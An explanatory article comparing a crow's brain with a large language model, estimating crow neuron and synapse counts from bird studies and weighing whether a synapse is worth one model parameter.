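# Comparing a crow's brain with a large language model: synapses, parameters and computation

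## What is being compared, and where does the crow figure come from?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Engineers usually give its size as the number of its parameters, which are the numbers in the program that training adjusts. A brain instead has synapses, the contacts through which one nerve cell influences another, and learning changes their strength. People who want to gauge the progress of language models therefore tend to compare the two counts and name an animal whose brain matches a current model. They have used bees, cats and mice, and in 2026 the crow was added as the supposed equal of a model with 10 trillion parameters.

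The crow figure comes from a comment on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. In June 2026 its users were discussing Max Leiter's *They're made out of weights*, a short story that reworks Terry Bisson's "They're Made Out of Meat" with a language model as the puzzling creature. One commenter argued that a parameter is closer to a synapse than to a whole nerve cell, or neuron, and that even the best models are therefore still small. The commenter took Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to have 10 trillion parameters and compared that with 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses in a human brain. Another user replied that a crow has about 10 trillion synapses, and added that animals with more skin need more brain to serve it, which might help explain how crows can use tools with so few synapses.

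Neither commenter cited a source. AInauten, in *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession*, found no announcement or technical paper from Anthropic behind the model's 10 trillion figure. There seems to be no published synapse count for any crow, and no earlier or more careful version of the claim that the second commenter could have been repeating. The crow figure still has some value because a short calculation from biologists' measurements can produce it, but the result depends heavily on which calculation one chooses.

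### A network small enough to work by hand

A neuron has an output fibre, called the axon, and input fibres, called dendrites. According to the Salk Institute, a synapse is a junction where the axon of one neuron connects to a dendrite of another. Chemicals cross the junction and influence whether the receiving neuron sends its own electrical signal. A single neuron can have thousands of synapses, some strong and some weak.

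An artificial neural network has this same general arrangement but almost none of the biology. It uses simple units instead of neurons, and a number called a weight represents the strength of each connection. Most of a model's parameters are these weights.

Suppose a toy network has just read the word "crow" and must choose between "flies" and "barks" as the next word. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token. In a real model the list can run to thousands of numbers. Here let "crow" be the pair 1 and 2. (Those two numbers are parameters as well, but the count is simpler without them.) Two units in the middle of the network each multiply the pair by their own weights and add up the results, and two output units then do the same with what the middle units produce:

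- First middle unit: 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5
- Second middle unit: 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1, which the unit replaces with 0
- Score for "flies": 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.0
- Score for "barks": 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5

"Flies" has the higher score, so the network outputs it. Replacing −1 with 0 crudely imitates a neuron that does not fire when its inputs do not excite it enough.

This network has four working units and eight weights. In biological terms, its size could be given as four neurons or eight synapses, but in a real brain synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of thousands. Training changes the weights. If the training text reads "crow flies", the training program adjusts the weights so that "flies" scores a little higher next time. Raising one weight from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, lifts the score from 2.0 to 2.25. A real training run repeatedly adjusts billions of weights in this way, and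 whatever the model knows afterwards is stored in the resulting numbers. The short blog item *Are You in the Weights?* is about the expression that comes from this. A person is "in the weights" if the model can recall them without searching the web.

Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token. If the toy network had a second set of eight weights, and a router with four weights that selected which set, or "expert", to use for each token, it would store 20 parameters. It would use only 12 of them for the token "crow", the router's four and the selected expert's eight. Engineers call this design a mixture-of-experts model, and they call the 20 its total parameters and the 12 its active parameters. The commenter who said Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters did not specify whether that was the total or the active count.

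### Three things that "size" can mean

As the toy network also shows, a network's size can mean how much it stores, how much arithmetic it does each second, or how much arithmetic was used to train it. The crow comparison is only about storage.

Total parameters are the natural count for comparing storage. At one byte each, a common compact format, 10 trillion parameters take up 10 terabytes. The Salk Institute reported an estimate of the brain's capacity based on measurements of neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The estimate was a petabyte or more, which is at least a hundred times as much. Nobody knows how to read a brain's contents out as bytes, so the petabyte is best taken as a rough ceiling on what the synapses could hold.

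The amount of arithmetic per second depends on the number of active parameters and how fast the system runs. The toy network with one expert did eight multiplications and four additions for its one token. A unit with thousands of inputs does nearly as many additions as multiplications, so the usual estimate is two operations, called FLOP, per active parameter per token. The Hacker News user joshjob42 applied this rule to a hypothetical model with one parameter for each of 100 trillion human synapses, all active for every token. Such a model needs 200 trillion FLOP per token. At 15 tokens a second, a speed taken from a forecast that compared it to how fast people "think" in words, the model would need about 3 petaFLOP/s, or 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

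The same rule gives a model with 10 trillion parameters 20 trillion FLOP per token, provided that it uses them all. If it uses one in eight, the figure drops to 2.5 trillion while the storage stays exactly as it was. The one-in-eight ratio is realistic enough: a LessWrong post about the growth of models, *Model Size Scaling in 2023 2031*, works with it. (LessWrong is a forum where people discuss AI and rationality.)

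Learning is the third quantity, and here the order of the two systems can reverse. Training Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, according to a guess in the LessWrong post. joshjob42's hypothetical brain-sized model would use a little under 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it ran day and night for thirty years at 3 petaFLOP/s, so the guess for Mythos 5 is around 450 times larger. The human brain is therefore 10 to 100 times the bigger of the two by stored numbers, if the first commenter is right, but hundreds of times smaller by the arithmetic spent on learning. Both training figures are uncertain, because the one for Mythos 5 is a forum guess and the one for the brain treats it as a language model running at reading speed. Still, the gap between them is wide enough that fairly large errors would not close it.

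Beren (2022), in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning*, calculated that a person who read nonstop for 80 years at 250 words a minute would read about 10 billion tokens. The language models of 2022 had already been trained on more than ten times as many. To some extent, a designer can make up for a smaller network by training it longer, or for shorter training by using a larger network. Two systems with the same number of parameters may therefore have learned from very different amounts of data. A crow learns from a few years of flying and looking at things, and that experience is hard to measure in tokens.

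### Cats, bees and the rules behind them

Very few people have counted the synapses in a whole brain, so those comparing an animal's brain with a model usually multiply its number of neurons by an assumed number of synapses per neuron. They then assume that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. These two assumptions form a conversion rule, and the rules people use differ considerably.

The best-known comparison comes from Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta. In a February 2024 interview, which the linguist Mark Liberman discussed in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), LeCun estimated that a house cat has 800 million neurons and multiplied by 2,000 to get 1.6 trillion synapses, which he treated as equivalent to parameters. The largest models of the time were about that size. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, was rumoured to consist of eight networks of 220 billion parameters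 each, or 1.76 trillion in all. LeCun argued that if models were already as big as a cat's brain and still could not plan or understand the physical world as a cat does, they were missing something conceptually important. Liberman objected that a synapse, together with the branching cells on either side of it, is much more complicated than one number in a network, and that the difference probably matters. In June 2026, the month of the crow comment, Liberman noted in *LLMs, cats, and fig trees* (2026) that a web comic had taken up the cat comparison.

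A year before LeCun's cat, a deliberately whimsical post on LessWrong had proposed the bee as a unit. One "beepower" was a billion parameters, because a bee has about a billion synapses in its forebrain. That billion is also a calculation. It starts from about 170,000 neurons in the mushroom bodies, the part of an insect's brain that the post treated as its forebrain. The post subtracted roughly a fifth, because the counting method tends to overcount, and multiplied the remaining 140,000 by 7,000 synapses per neuron, a figure taken from human brains. On this scale GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, equals 175 bees and is about level with a hedgehog or a quail. Google's PaLM, at 540 bees, is about level with a chinchilla, but no one had counted a chinchilla's neurons either, so the post used the number for rabbits.

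The animal matched to a model depends on the conversion rule. *Scales of digital brains*, an informal plan for a video, puts GPT-3 level with a frog and GPT-4 level with a mouse, where LeCun had a cat. It gives the mouse 70 million neurons and a trillion connections, or about 14,000 per neuron, while its figures for bees and humans work out at 1,000 per neuron. The neuron counts are also uncertain. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, gives a cat around 100 million neurons, an eighth of LeCun's figure. With that count, LeCun's rule gives the cat 200 billion parameters, not much more than GPT-3 has.

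Beren's estimate was more careful than most, and its result is the hardest to reconcile with the crow figure. Beren assumed 1,000 synapses per neuron, the low end of the published range of 1,000 to 10,000 for the main type of cell in the human cortex. Many other neurons probably have fewer, and Beren admitted that 1,000 is also an easy number to work with. This gives 16 trillion parameters for the cortex's 16 billion neurons. Applying the same number to the 70 billion neurons of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, would make it by far the largest part of the total, but nearly all of those neurons are tiny granule cells with around five synapses each. Beren therefore estimated no more than about a trillion parameters for the cerebellum, and 10 to 30 trillion for the whole human brain.

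By that estimate, a model with 10 trillion parameters is at the lower end of the range for a human brain rather than comparable to a crow's. Beren expected the estimate to be off by a factor of ten, perhaps a hundred, and a factor of ten is enough to reach the 100 trillion or more that the Hacker News commenter assumed.

That commenter's own numbers do not quite fit together either. In the same comment, they equated one neuron with 100 to 1,000 weights, which gives 8.6 to 86 trillion weights for the 86 billion neurons of a human brain. The lower end is below the size they gave for Mythos 5.

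Others have gone far in the opposite direction. The Hacker News user throwup238 divided 150 million synapses by 57,000 neurons to get 2,632 synapses per neuron, and from that estimated about 260 trillion synapses in a human brain. But throwup238 thought one parameter per synapse was too coarse, and suggested counting the ion channels, the molecular gates through which charged particles enter and leave a cell. With 10 to 100 channels at each synapse and at least 10 parameters for each channel, the human total rises at least a hundredfold, to 26,000 trillion parameters or more.

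A simple way to compare the rules is to calculate how many neurons an animal would need under each one to have 10 trillion parameters.

| Rule | Parameters per neuron | Neurons needed for 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| throwup238, counting ion channels | about 263,000 or more | 38 million or fewer |
| The bee unit | 7,000 | 1.4 billion |
| throwup238, one parameter per synapse | 2,632 | 3.8 billion |
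| LeCun's cat | 2,000 | 5 billion |
| Beren, outside the cerebellum | 1,000 | 10 billion |
| The Hacker News commenter | 100 to 1,000 | 10 to 100 billion |

The estimates range from about half a mouse brain to slightly more than a human brain. People have drawn different conclusions from the same kind of calculation. LeCun saw a match in size and concluded that the models lacked something. The commenter who brought up Mythos 5 saw a shortfall and concluded that larger models had plenty of room to improve. A reader of the bee post argued that the one-to-one rule was wrong, and that each parameter was probably worth 10 or even 100 synapses, because the models could already do so much with so few parameters. In *The secret of lightness*, Sloan (2026) argued that a good reasoning program ought to be possible with about 30 billion parameters. He then imagined a critic asking whether he wanted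 to build a beetle's brain, given that a human brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses.

A crow has very roughly one to two billion neurons. Multiplying by the bee unit's 7,000 synapses per neuron gives 7 to 14 trillion synapses. By that method, "about a crow's worth" is a fair description of 10 trillion, and the figure may well have arisen this way. LeCun's multiplier gives 2 to 4 trillion, and Beren's gives 1 to 2 trillion at most. The multiplier of 7,000 comes from human brains, and only measurements of bird brains can show whether it suits a bird.

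## How many neurons and synapses does a crow have?

A carrion crow has about 820 million neurons in its telencephalon, the forebrain, which holds the regions most involved in learning and problem solving. Neuroscientists have counted these neurons, and the figure is fairly secure. The number of synapses has to be estimated from another animal. Electron microscopists have measured synapses in the zebra finch, which is also a songbird, so the estimate doesn't depend on data from human brains. If crow tissue resembles finch tissue, the crow's telencephalon has roughly 4 trillion synapses. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and most of the likely corrections would lower it.

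### Counting neurons in dissolved tissue

A crow's telencephalon holds too many neurons to count one by one. The traditional method, stereology, is to cut the tissue into thin slices, count the cells in small sample areas under a microscope, and scale up to the whole volume. Neurons are denser in some places than in others, so the result depends on how well the sample areas represent the rest. The isotropic fractionator, a method Herculano-Houzel and Lent published in 2005, removes this unevenness by turning the tissue into a liquid. Detergent breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid ("isotropic" here means the same throughout). Researchers can then count the nuclei in a few drops and scale up to the entire piece of brain.

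Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, used this method on four carrion crows, four hooded crows and four rooks, as well as on pigeons, chickens and ostriches. The crows and rooks came from hunters in Germany and Austria, who had killed them during regular pest control. The procedure went as follows:

1. The team preserved each brain in a fixative, cut one hemisphere into slices 80 micrometres thick, and separated the slices into six regions of the telencephalon with fine blades under a microscope.
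2. They weighed the tissue from each region and ground it up in a salt solution with detergent.
3. They added DAPI, a dye that binds to DNA and makes nuclei glow, and counted the glowing nuclei in at least four samples of 10 microlitres. If the samples differed too much from one another, they counted more. Multiplying the average up to the full volume of liquid gave the number of cells.
4. They treated part of the liquid with an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and checked 500 randomly chosen nuclei for it. This gave the share of cells that were neurons. The others are mostly glia, which support and maintain neurons.

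As a made-up example, suppose one region yields 40 millilitres of liquid, and a researcher counts 150 nuclei in a ten-thousandth of a millilitre. That is 1.5 million nuclei per millilitre, or 60 million in the region. If 340 nuclei in a sample of 500 nuclei carry the neuron marker, 68% of the cells are neurons, so the region has about 41 million neurons. With a sample of that size, chance shifts the share by only about two percentage points in either direction.

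Unlike mammals, birds have red blood cells with nuclei, which complicates the count. Ströckens and colleagues recognised these cells by their elongated shape and natural glow in red and green light, and left them out.

The method assumes that every cell ends up in the liquid and that each has exactly one nucleus, as *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* points out. It also misses the few types of neuron that lack NeuN. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a study of carnivores that used the same technique, gives mitral cells and Purkinje cells as examples and treats them as too rare to affect the totals. Ströckens and colleagues cite checks by at least three independent groups, who found the method at least as accurate and precise as stereology. Unlike synapse estimates, the count does not depend on the tissue's volume, because a preserved brain can shrink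 or swell without gaining or losing any nuclei.

### The counts for crows

Ströckens and colleagues' table covers only one hemisphere of each brain, because the team dissected one half and stored the other for later work. Its figure of 409.9 million neurons for a carrion crow is therefore about half the total. The figures for both hemispheres below are double those in the table, assuming the two halves are alike.

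| Species | Neurons in one hemisphere of the telencephalon | Neurons in both | Weight of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrion crow | 409.9 million | 820 million | 5.0 g |
| Hooded crow | 352.7 million | 705 million | 5.3 g |
| Rook | 483.0 million | 966 million | 4.8 g |

With only four birds per species, these averages are not very precise. The standard error for the carrion crow is 48.9 million neurons per hemisphere, so single birds typically differed from the average by about 98 million, or 24%. A 95% confidence interval for both hemispheres together is roughly 510 million to 1.13 billion neurons. Carrion and hooded crows differ by less than the uncertainty in the comparison, so the table does not show that one has more neurons than the other. The spread presumably includes both real variation among crows and error in cutting and counting, but four birds are too few to separate the two.

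All of these neurons are in the telencephalon. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) also reports counts for other parts of the brain. It found that parrots and songbirds, which include crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Corvids, the crow family, also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the telencephalon.

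Most of the other neurons are in the cerebellum. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compiles neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. The cerebellum held the largest share of the brain's neurons in every mammal, while the telencephalon held the largest share in the branch of birds that includes hawks, owls, parrots and songbirds. The rest of the brain held a negligible share in both birds and mammals.

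*Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports, from the data of Olkowicz and colleagues, that songbirds average 0.98 neurons in the pallium for each neuron in the cerebellum. A carrion crow has about 672 million neurons in its pallium, so at that ratio it would have about 690 million in its cerebellum. The whole brain would then have about 1.5 billion. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since corvids have a higher ratio of pallial to cerebellar neurons than most songbirds.

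### From a block of finch brain to a crow

Researchers can't count synapses in a suspension of ground tissue because grinding destroys them. Synapses are also a fraction of a micrometre across, and only an electron microscope shows them reliably. Because this imaging is slow, researchers count the synapses in a very small block of tissue and divide by its volume to get a synapse density. They then multiply that density by the volume of a brain region to estimate how many synapses the region contains.

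*The songbird basal ganglia connectome* (Rother, Januszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such block from a bird. (A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which.) The block came from an adult male zebra finch's Area X, a region that the bird needs to learn its song. Area X is part of the basal ganglia, which lie in the lower part of the telencephalon. The microscope photographed the face of the block, shaved off a layer about 25 nanometres thick, and repeated this through the whole depth. Software then traced the cells from image to image, reconstructing 8,576 neurons and finding about 20 million synapses.

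The block measured 256 by 256 by 384 micrometres, a volume of 25.2 million cubic micrometres. Dividing 20 million synapses by this volume gives 0.8 synapses per cubic micrometre, or about 800 million per cubic millimetre.

Brain tissue weighs about 1.04 grams per cubic centimetre, so the carrion crow's 5.0-gram telencephalon has a volume of roughly 4,800 cubic millimetres. Multiplying this volume by the finch's synapse density gives 3.8 trillion synapses, or 4,700 for each of the crow's 820 million neurons. The same calculation gives 4.1 trillion synapses for the hooded crow and 3.7 trillion for the rook.

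The rook has the most neurons of the three species, but the volume method gives it the fewest synapses because its telencephalon is the lightest. If we assumed a fixed number of synapses per neuron, it would have the most. The choice of method affects the total more than the ranking. The finch block has 20 million synapses and 8,576 neurons, or about 2,300 synapses per neuron. If a crow's neurons have that many each, its telencephalon has 1.9 trillion synapses, half of what the volume method gives.

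The gap arises because the finch's neurons are packed more tightly. Area X has at least 340,000 neurons per cubic millimetre and the carrion crow's telencephalon has about 170,000, so each crow neuron has twice as much space around it. If synapse density is roughly the same in both birds, a crow neuron should have about twice as many synapses as a finch neuron. If the number of synapses per neuron is the same, crow tissue should have half the finch's synapse density. The crow data don't show which is correct. The figure of 2,300 is a little high because it divides all 20 million synapses in the block by only the 8,576 neurons with enough of their branches inside it to reconstruct, although some of those synapses are on other neurons.

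### Other measurements in birds and mammals

Area X is in the lower telencephalon, while the pallium makes up about 86% of the carrion crow's telencephalon by weight. Measurements from a bird's pallium would therefore be a better guide, and two groups have made them in HVC, a small region that generates the finch's song. (The letters once stood for a longer name and now serve as a name in themselves.)

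In *Excitatory and inhibitory synapse reorganization immediately after critical sensory experience* (2018), Huang, Khaled and colleagues counted synapses in the HVC of young male zebra finches without reconstructing a whole block of tissue. They laid a grid of small squares over pairs of neighbouring slices and counted the synapses that appeared in one slice but not the next, so that they didn't count a large synapse several times. With about 100 squares and 180 synapses per bird, they found densities of 500 to 800 million per cubic millimetre, in line with earlier studies of HVC. At those densities, a crow's telencephalon would have 2.4 to 3.9 trillion synapses. The top of this range matches the estimate from Area X, which a different laboratory obtained by a different method.

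Kornfeld, Benezra and colleagues (2017), in *EM connectomics reveals axonal target variation in a sequence-generating network*, instead calculated the number of synapses on one type of cell, the HVC neurons that set the timing of the song. They multiplied the measured number of synapses per micrometre of dendrite by the total dendrite length, about 3.2 millimetres per cell. This gave 786 excitatory synapses, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and 1,144 inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. At the combined figure of 1,930 synapses per neuron, a crow's telencephalon would have 1.6 trillion.

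This cell type is probably not typical. Inhibitory synapses made up 59% of the synapses on Kornfeld's cells, but no more than about 29% of those in HVC as a whole in any of Huang's groups of birds, so a much larger share of the synapses on other cells must be excitatory. Kornfeld and colleagues put the number of timing cells at about 40,000 and the volume of HVC at 0.35 cubic millimetres. Together the timing cells would receive 77 million synapses, while the densities from Huang and colleagues imply 175 to 280 million for the region, so more than half must be on other cells. One of the other main types, which sends its output to Area X, has over three times as many spines (small bumps on which excitatory synapses usually sit) per micrometre of dendrite. The average HVC neuron may well have more than 1,930 synapses.

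Published synapse densities for mammalian cortex vary widely. One figure for human cortex is 150 million per cubic millimetre, a fifth of the finch's density, which would give the crow only 0.7 trillion synapses. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, a study of the human entorhinal cortex, reports 1,345 synapses in 2,585 cubic micrometres of its outermost layer. This is 520 million per cubic millimetre, more than three times the first figure. The study excluded cell bodies and blood vessels, which raises the density, but these would have to fill over two thirds of the cortex to explain the whole difference. For the mouse cortex, *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* gives about 1 billion per cubic millimetre.

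*Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide* (Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues, 2020) reports the highest density in this group, an average of 2.1 billion excitatory synapses per cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, again excluding cell bodies and vessels. The table applies these densities and some simple multipliers to a carrion crow's telencephalon.

| Assumption | Synapses in the telencephalon | Synapses per neuron |
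|---|---|---|
| Human cortex, 150 million per mm³ | 0.7 trillion | 880 |
| 1,000 per neuron, as in Beren's rule | 0.8 trillion | 1,000 |
| Song-timing cells, Kornfeld and colleagues | 1.6 trillion | 1,930 |
| 2,000 per neuron, as in LeCun's rule | 1.6 trillion | 2,000 |
| Area X per neuron, Rother and colleagues | 1.9 trillion | 2,300 |
| Human entorhinal cortex, outermost layer | 2.5 trillion | 3,100 |
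| HVC by volume, Huang and colleagues | 2.4 to 3.9 trillion | 2,900 to 4,700 |
| Area X by volume, Rother and colleagues | 3.8 trillion | 4,700 |
| 5,000 per neuron | 4.1 trillion | 5,000 |
| Mouse cortex, 1 billion per mm³ | 4.8 trillion | 5,900 |
| 7,000 per neuron, as in the bee unit | 5.7 trillion | 7,000 |
| Mouse hippocampus, 2.1 billion per mm³ | 10.3 trillion | 12,600 |

Measurements from birds suggest that a carrion crow has between 1.6 and 3.9 trillion synapses in its telencephalon. It would need about 12,200 synapses per neuron, or 2.1 billion per cubic millimetre, to have 10 trillion there. That density is 2.6 times the highest that either group found in a finch. The mouse hippocampus has it, but a crow would need it throughout its telencephalon, including the space that cell bodies and blood vessels occupy.

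The bee unit's multiplier of 7,000 synapses per neuron also looks too high for a crow, because crow neurons are tightly packed. With 170,000 neurons, a cubic millimetre of tissue would need 1.2 billion synapses, more than the same volume of mouse cortex contains. LeCun's figure of 2,000 per neuron was meant for cats, but it is closer to what Kornfeld and Rother found in finches.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

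The 3.8 trillion figure depends on a single finch and on software that makes some errors in detecting synapses. Rother and colleagues checked the software against human judgement and reported an F1 score of 0.88, which combines the share of real synapses it finds with the share of its detections that are real. If it misses about as many synapses as it wrongly adds, the total is about right. At the extremes, if every error were a false detection, the real number would be 21% lower and the crow estimate would fall to 3.0 trillion. If every error were a miss, the real number would be 27% higher and the estimate would rise to 4.9 trillion. Detection is unlikely to be the largest source of error.

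Preparing tissue for an electron microscope also changes its size. Huang and colleagues measured this by comparing landmarks such as blood vessels before and after each step. Embedding the tissue in resin expanded it slightly, but cutting compressed it by 18% in the direction of the knife, and the finished slices had 16% less volume than the wet tissue. The team corrected their densities accordingly. Santuy and colleagues made a similar correction for their mouse tissue, which shrank to 86% of its original volume. If the finch block from Area X had shrunk by that much before imaging and its dimensions are those of the shrunken tissue, the density in the living bird would be closer to 0.7 per cubic micrometre and the crow would have 3.3 trillion synapses.

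The crow measurement has a similar problem, but it could push the result the other way. Ströckens and colleagues weighed the tissue after it had spent weeks in fixative and been treated with sugar and salt solutions. If the tissue had lost weight by then, a living crow's telencephalon is larger than 4,800 cubic millimetres and could hold more synapses.

Synapse density also depends on what a bird has learned. Huang and colleagues raised young finches out of hearing of adult song, then gave some of them an adult male as a tutor. After one day, the tutored birds had 26% fewer excitatory synapses per unit of volume in HVC than untutored birds of the same age, and about 20% more inhibitory synapses. After 24 days, both kinds had declined, excitatory synapses by 37% and inhibitory ones by 30%. Tutoring did not change HVC's volume much, so the lower density reflects a real loss of synapses. Among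 eight tutored birds, those that copied the song best tended to have the fewest excitatory synapses (a correlation of −0.77). But in a second experiment, the density of excitatory synapses in tutored birds rose again between 60 and 90 days of age.

A crow's total number of synapses might therefore change with age and experience, so a count from one bird on one day may not hold later. HVC is a small, specialised region, so a change of a third there does not mean that the whole telencephalon changes as much. But the experiment does show that an animal can learn something and end up with fewer synapses. A language model's parameter count normally stays the same throughout training, and only the parameters' values change.

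The larger uncertainty is whether synapse densities in song regions are representative of the rest of a songbird's brain. Area X and HVC are both specialised for song, so they are weak evidence about the regions that make up most of a crow's telencephalon. Santuy and colleagues estimated synapse densities in over a hundred regions of the mouse brain. The cortex and hippocampus were among the densest, the pallidum was sparse, and the striatum varied widely. Area X contains cell types that in mammals are split between the striatum and pallidum. If birds followed the mouse pattern, the crow's pallium would be denser than Area X, and the estimate of 3.8 trillion synapses would be too low. However, the only direct evidence from a bird's pallium is the densities in HVC, which are no higher than the Area X figure and so don't support raising the estimate.

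A crow's synapses may also be sparser than a finch's, because its brain is larger. According to Kverková and colleagues, neurons generally become less densely packed as brains get larger. Human cortex also has fewer synapses per cubic millimetre than mouse cortex, on either of the human figures above. However, Ströckens and colleagues cite evidence that the mass of the pallium in songbirds and parrots grows almost in proportion to its number of neurons. The average neuron therefore stays about the same size in a bigger brain, which makes a finch a better stand-in for a crow than a mouse is for a human. Measuring synapse density in a block of crow pallium the size of the finch block would settle much of this.

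Finally, some signals in the brain do not pass through synapses, so even an accurate synapse count does not include them. In her thesis on the same finch, *Connectomic Analyses of Songbird Area X*, Rother (2026) found that axons releasing dopamine or acetylcholine often had packets of these chemicals away from any synapse. This fits with earlier evidence that such axons can release the chemicals into the surrounding tissue, where many cells may respond.

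### The rest of the brain

The comparison on Hacker News was with a whole crow, so the cerebellum and the smaller parts of the brain should count too. They add many neurons but probably few synapses. Beren's upper estimate for the human cerebellum is equivalent to about 14 synapses per neuron. At that rate, a crow's cerebellum with 690 million neurons would have about 10 billion synapses, or 0.01 trillion. Even 100 synapses per neuron would add only 0.07 trillion to the crow's total.

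Volume also gives a generous upper limit. If everything outside the telencephalon took up half as much space as the telencephalon and had the same synapse density as Area X, it would add 1.9 trillion synapses, for a total of 5.8 trillion. The true addition is probably smaller, because Santuy and colleagues found low densities in the mouse's cerebellum and brainstem. To reach a total of 10 trillion at the finch's density, the rest of the brain would need a volume of about 7,700 cubic millimetres, or 1.6 times that of the telencephalon, but the telencephalon is the largest part of a crow's brain.

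Multiplying the 1.5 billion neurons in a crow's brain by the human figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron gives 10.5 trillion synapses, but nearly half of those neurons are in the cerebellum, where a typical cell has only a handful of synapses. Excluding the cerebellum reduces the estimate to 5.7 trillion, and using the finch figure of 4,700 synapses per neuron reduces it further, to 3.8 trillion.

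## Is one synapse worth one parameter?

The rule that one synapse equals one parameter has a reasonable basis. Both give a connection an adjustable strength, and both far outnumber the units they connect. A crow may have about 4,700 synapses per neuron in its telencephalon, and a unit with several thousand inputs in a large language model has a weight for each one. Synapses are therefore a much better match for parameters than neurons are.

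The rule is harder to defend in detail, because some differences between synapses and parameters make a synapse worth more than one parameter, and others make it worth less.

### Noise, fast changes and duplicates

A synapse often releases no transmitter when a spike reaches it. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, calculated how many spikes it takes to average out this randomness. If a synapse responds to each spike with probability p, the number of responses to n spikes has a relative spread of √((1 − p)/(np)). A synapse that responds to one spike in ten needs 1,306 spikes to bring the spread down to 8.3%, the precision they had found in real synapses. This takes almost 22 minutes at one spike per second. A synapse that responds to half of spikes needs 145, which takes about two and a half minutes at the same rate.

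By contrast, a weight of 0.8 multiplies its input by 0.8 every time. A crow that has to react within a fraction of a second cannot wait for a synapse's noisy responses to average out, so it presumably relies on many synapses at once, and each counts for less. But the noise may be useful. Bartol and colleagues compare it to dropout, in which engineers switch off a random part of a network at each training step so that the network does not fit its training data too closely.

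The strength of a synapse also changes while it is in use. During a rapid burst of spikes, a synapse with a low chance of releasing neurotransmitter first becomes more responsive and then slowly weakens, while one with a high chance weakens quickly. Modeling this takes several numbers per synapse, including a resting strength and the speeds at which it strengthens, weakens and recovers. This suggests a synapse is worth more than one parameter, but only if learning sets the extra numbers separately for each synapse. The extra numbers add almost nothing to what the brain can store if all synapses of one type share them.

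Language models also have fast changes. Nearly all large models are transformers, which recalculate for each token how strongly to draw on each earlier one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes another mechanism that uses the input to recalculate some of the strengths with which layers pass on their results. The parameters stay fixed in both cases.

Two neurons can also have several synapses between them. Some pairs of large cells in the cortex have four to eight. One weight normally connects two units in a model, so a synapse count may overstate the number of distinct connections. Bartol and colleagues found that when one axon formed two synapses on the same dendrite, the two were nearly the same size, so the second adds little information. However, they found only ten such pairs among 287 complete spines. Their block of tissue was 6 micrometres wide,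 so it would have missed duplicates on more distant branches of the same cell.

Some synapses are also silent, meaning they have the structure of a synapse but lack the working receptors to pass on a signal under normal conditions. Counts from electron microscope images usually include them. A model's parameter count also includes weights at or near zero, so counting silent synapses skews the comparison less than it otherwise would.

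### Learned wiring and reused weights

Engineers decide the wiring of a transformer before training starts. Within a layer, each unit typically receives every number in the layer's input, and training can change only the weights. In a brain, synapses grow and disappear even in adulthood. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* cites dendritic spine turnover of up to 15% per day in the sensory cortex of rodents, and 5% in the motor cortex. The pattern of connections can therefore be part of what an animal has learned.

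Information theory offers a way to count this. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* applies the formula separately to the number of strengths a synapse can have and to the number of places where it could have grown. van Son (2018), in *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations*, estimated that a full description of one human synapse takes about 50 bits:

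- 20 bits to say which of a million nearby neurons it comes from
- 10 to 13 bits for its position on the receiving cell
- 16 bits for the state of its two sides
- 4 bits for the delay of the incoming signal

van Son calls these crude, ballpark figures, and the 20 bits are probably too many if all that matters is which neurons are connected. They identify each partner in a numbered list, but the order of the list carries no information. Suppose a crow neuron receives 4,700 synapses from a million candidates, each from a different neuron. Choosing that set takes about 43,000 bits, or 9 per synapse. Even so, this is a lot of information that the one-to-one rule ignores. An ordinary transformer layer could copy the neuron's wiring only by giving it a weight for each of the million candidates, or 213 weights per synapse, nearly all of them zero.

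Nobody knows how many of those 9 bits reflect learning. Much of a brain's wiring must come from the way it grows, or from chance. Turnover also limits how long wiring can store information. If every spine were equally likely to disappear, turnover of 15% per day would leave only a third of the original spines after a week. Lasting memories would have to depend on a more stable group of synapses.

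One parameter may do the work of many synapses, because a model reuses its weights. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes models that can read a million tokens at once, so a single weight may take part in a million calculations for one document. A synapse stays in one place and handles only the signals that arrive there. A crow needs separate synapses to recognise a hawk on the left and on the right of its field of view, at least in the early stages of vision, while a program can apply one set of weights to every part of a picture.

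Training may widen the gap, because a training program uses a single overall error to work out how to adjust every weight in the model, whereas a synapse can respond only to the signals that reach it. Brains may therefore use their synapses less efficiently than models use their weights, but no one has measured by how much.

### How many bits a synapse can hold

These differences do not give a single conversion rate between synapses and parameters. The two can also be compared by how much information each can store, and there is at least some data on that.

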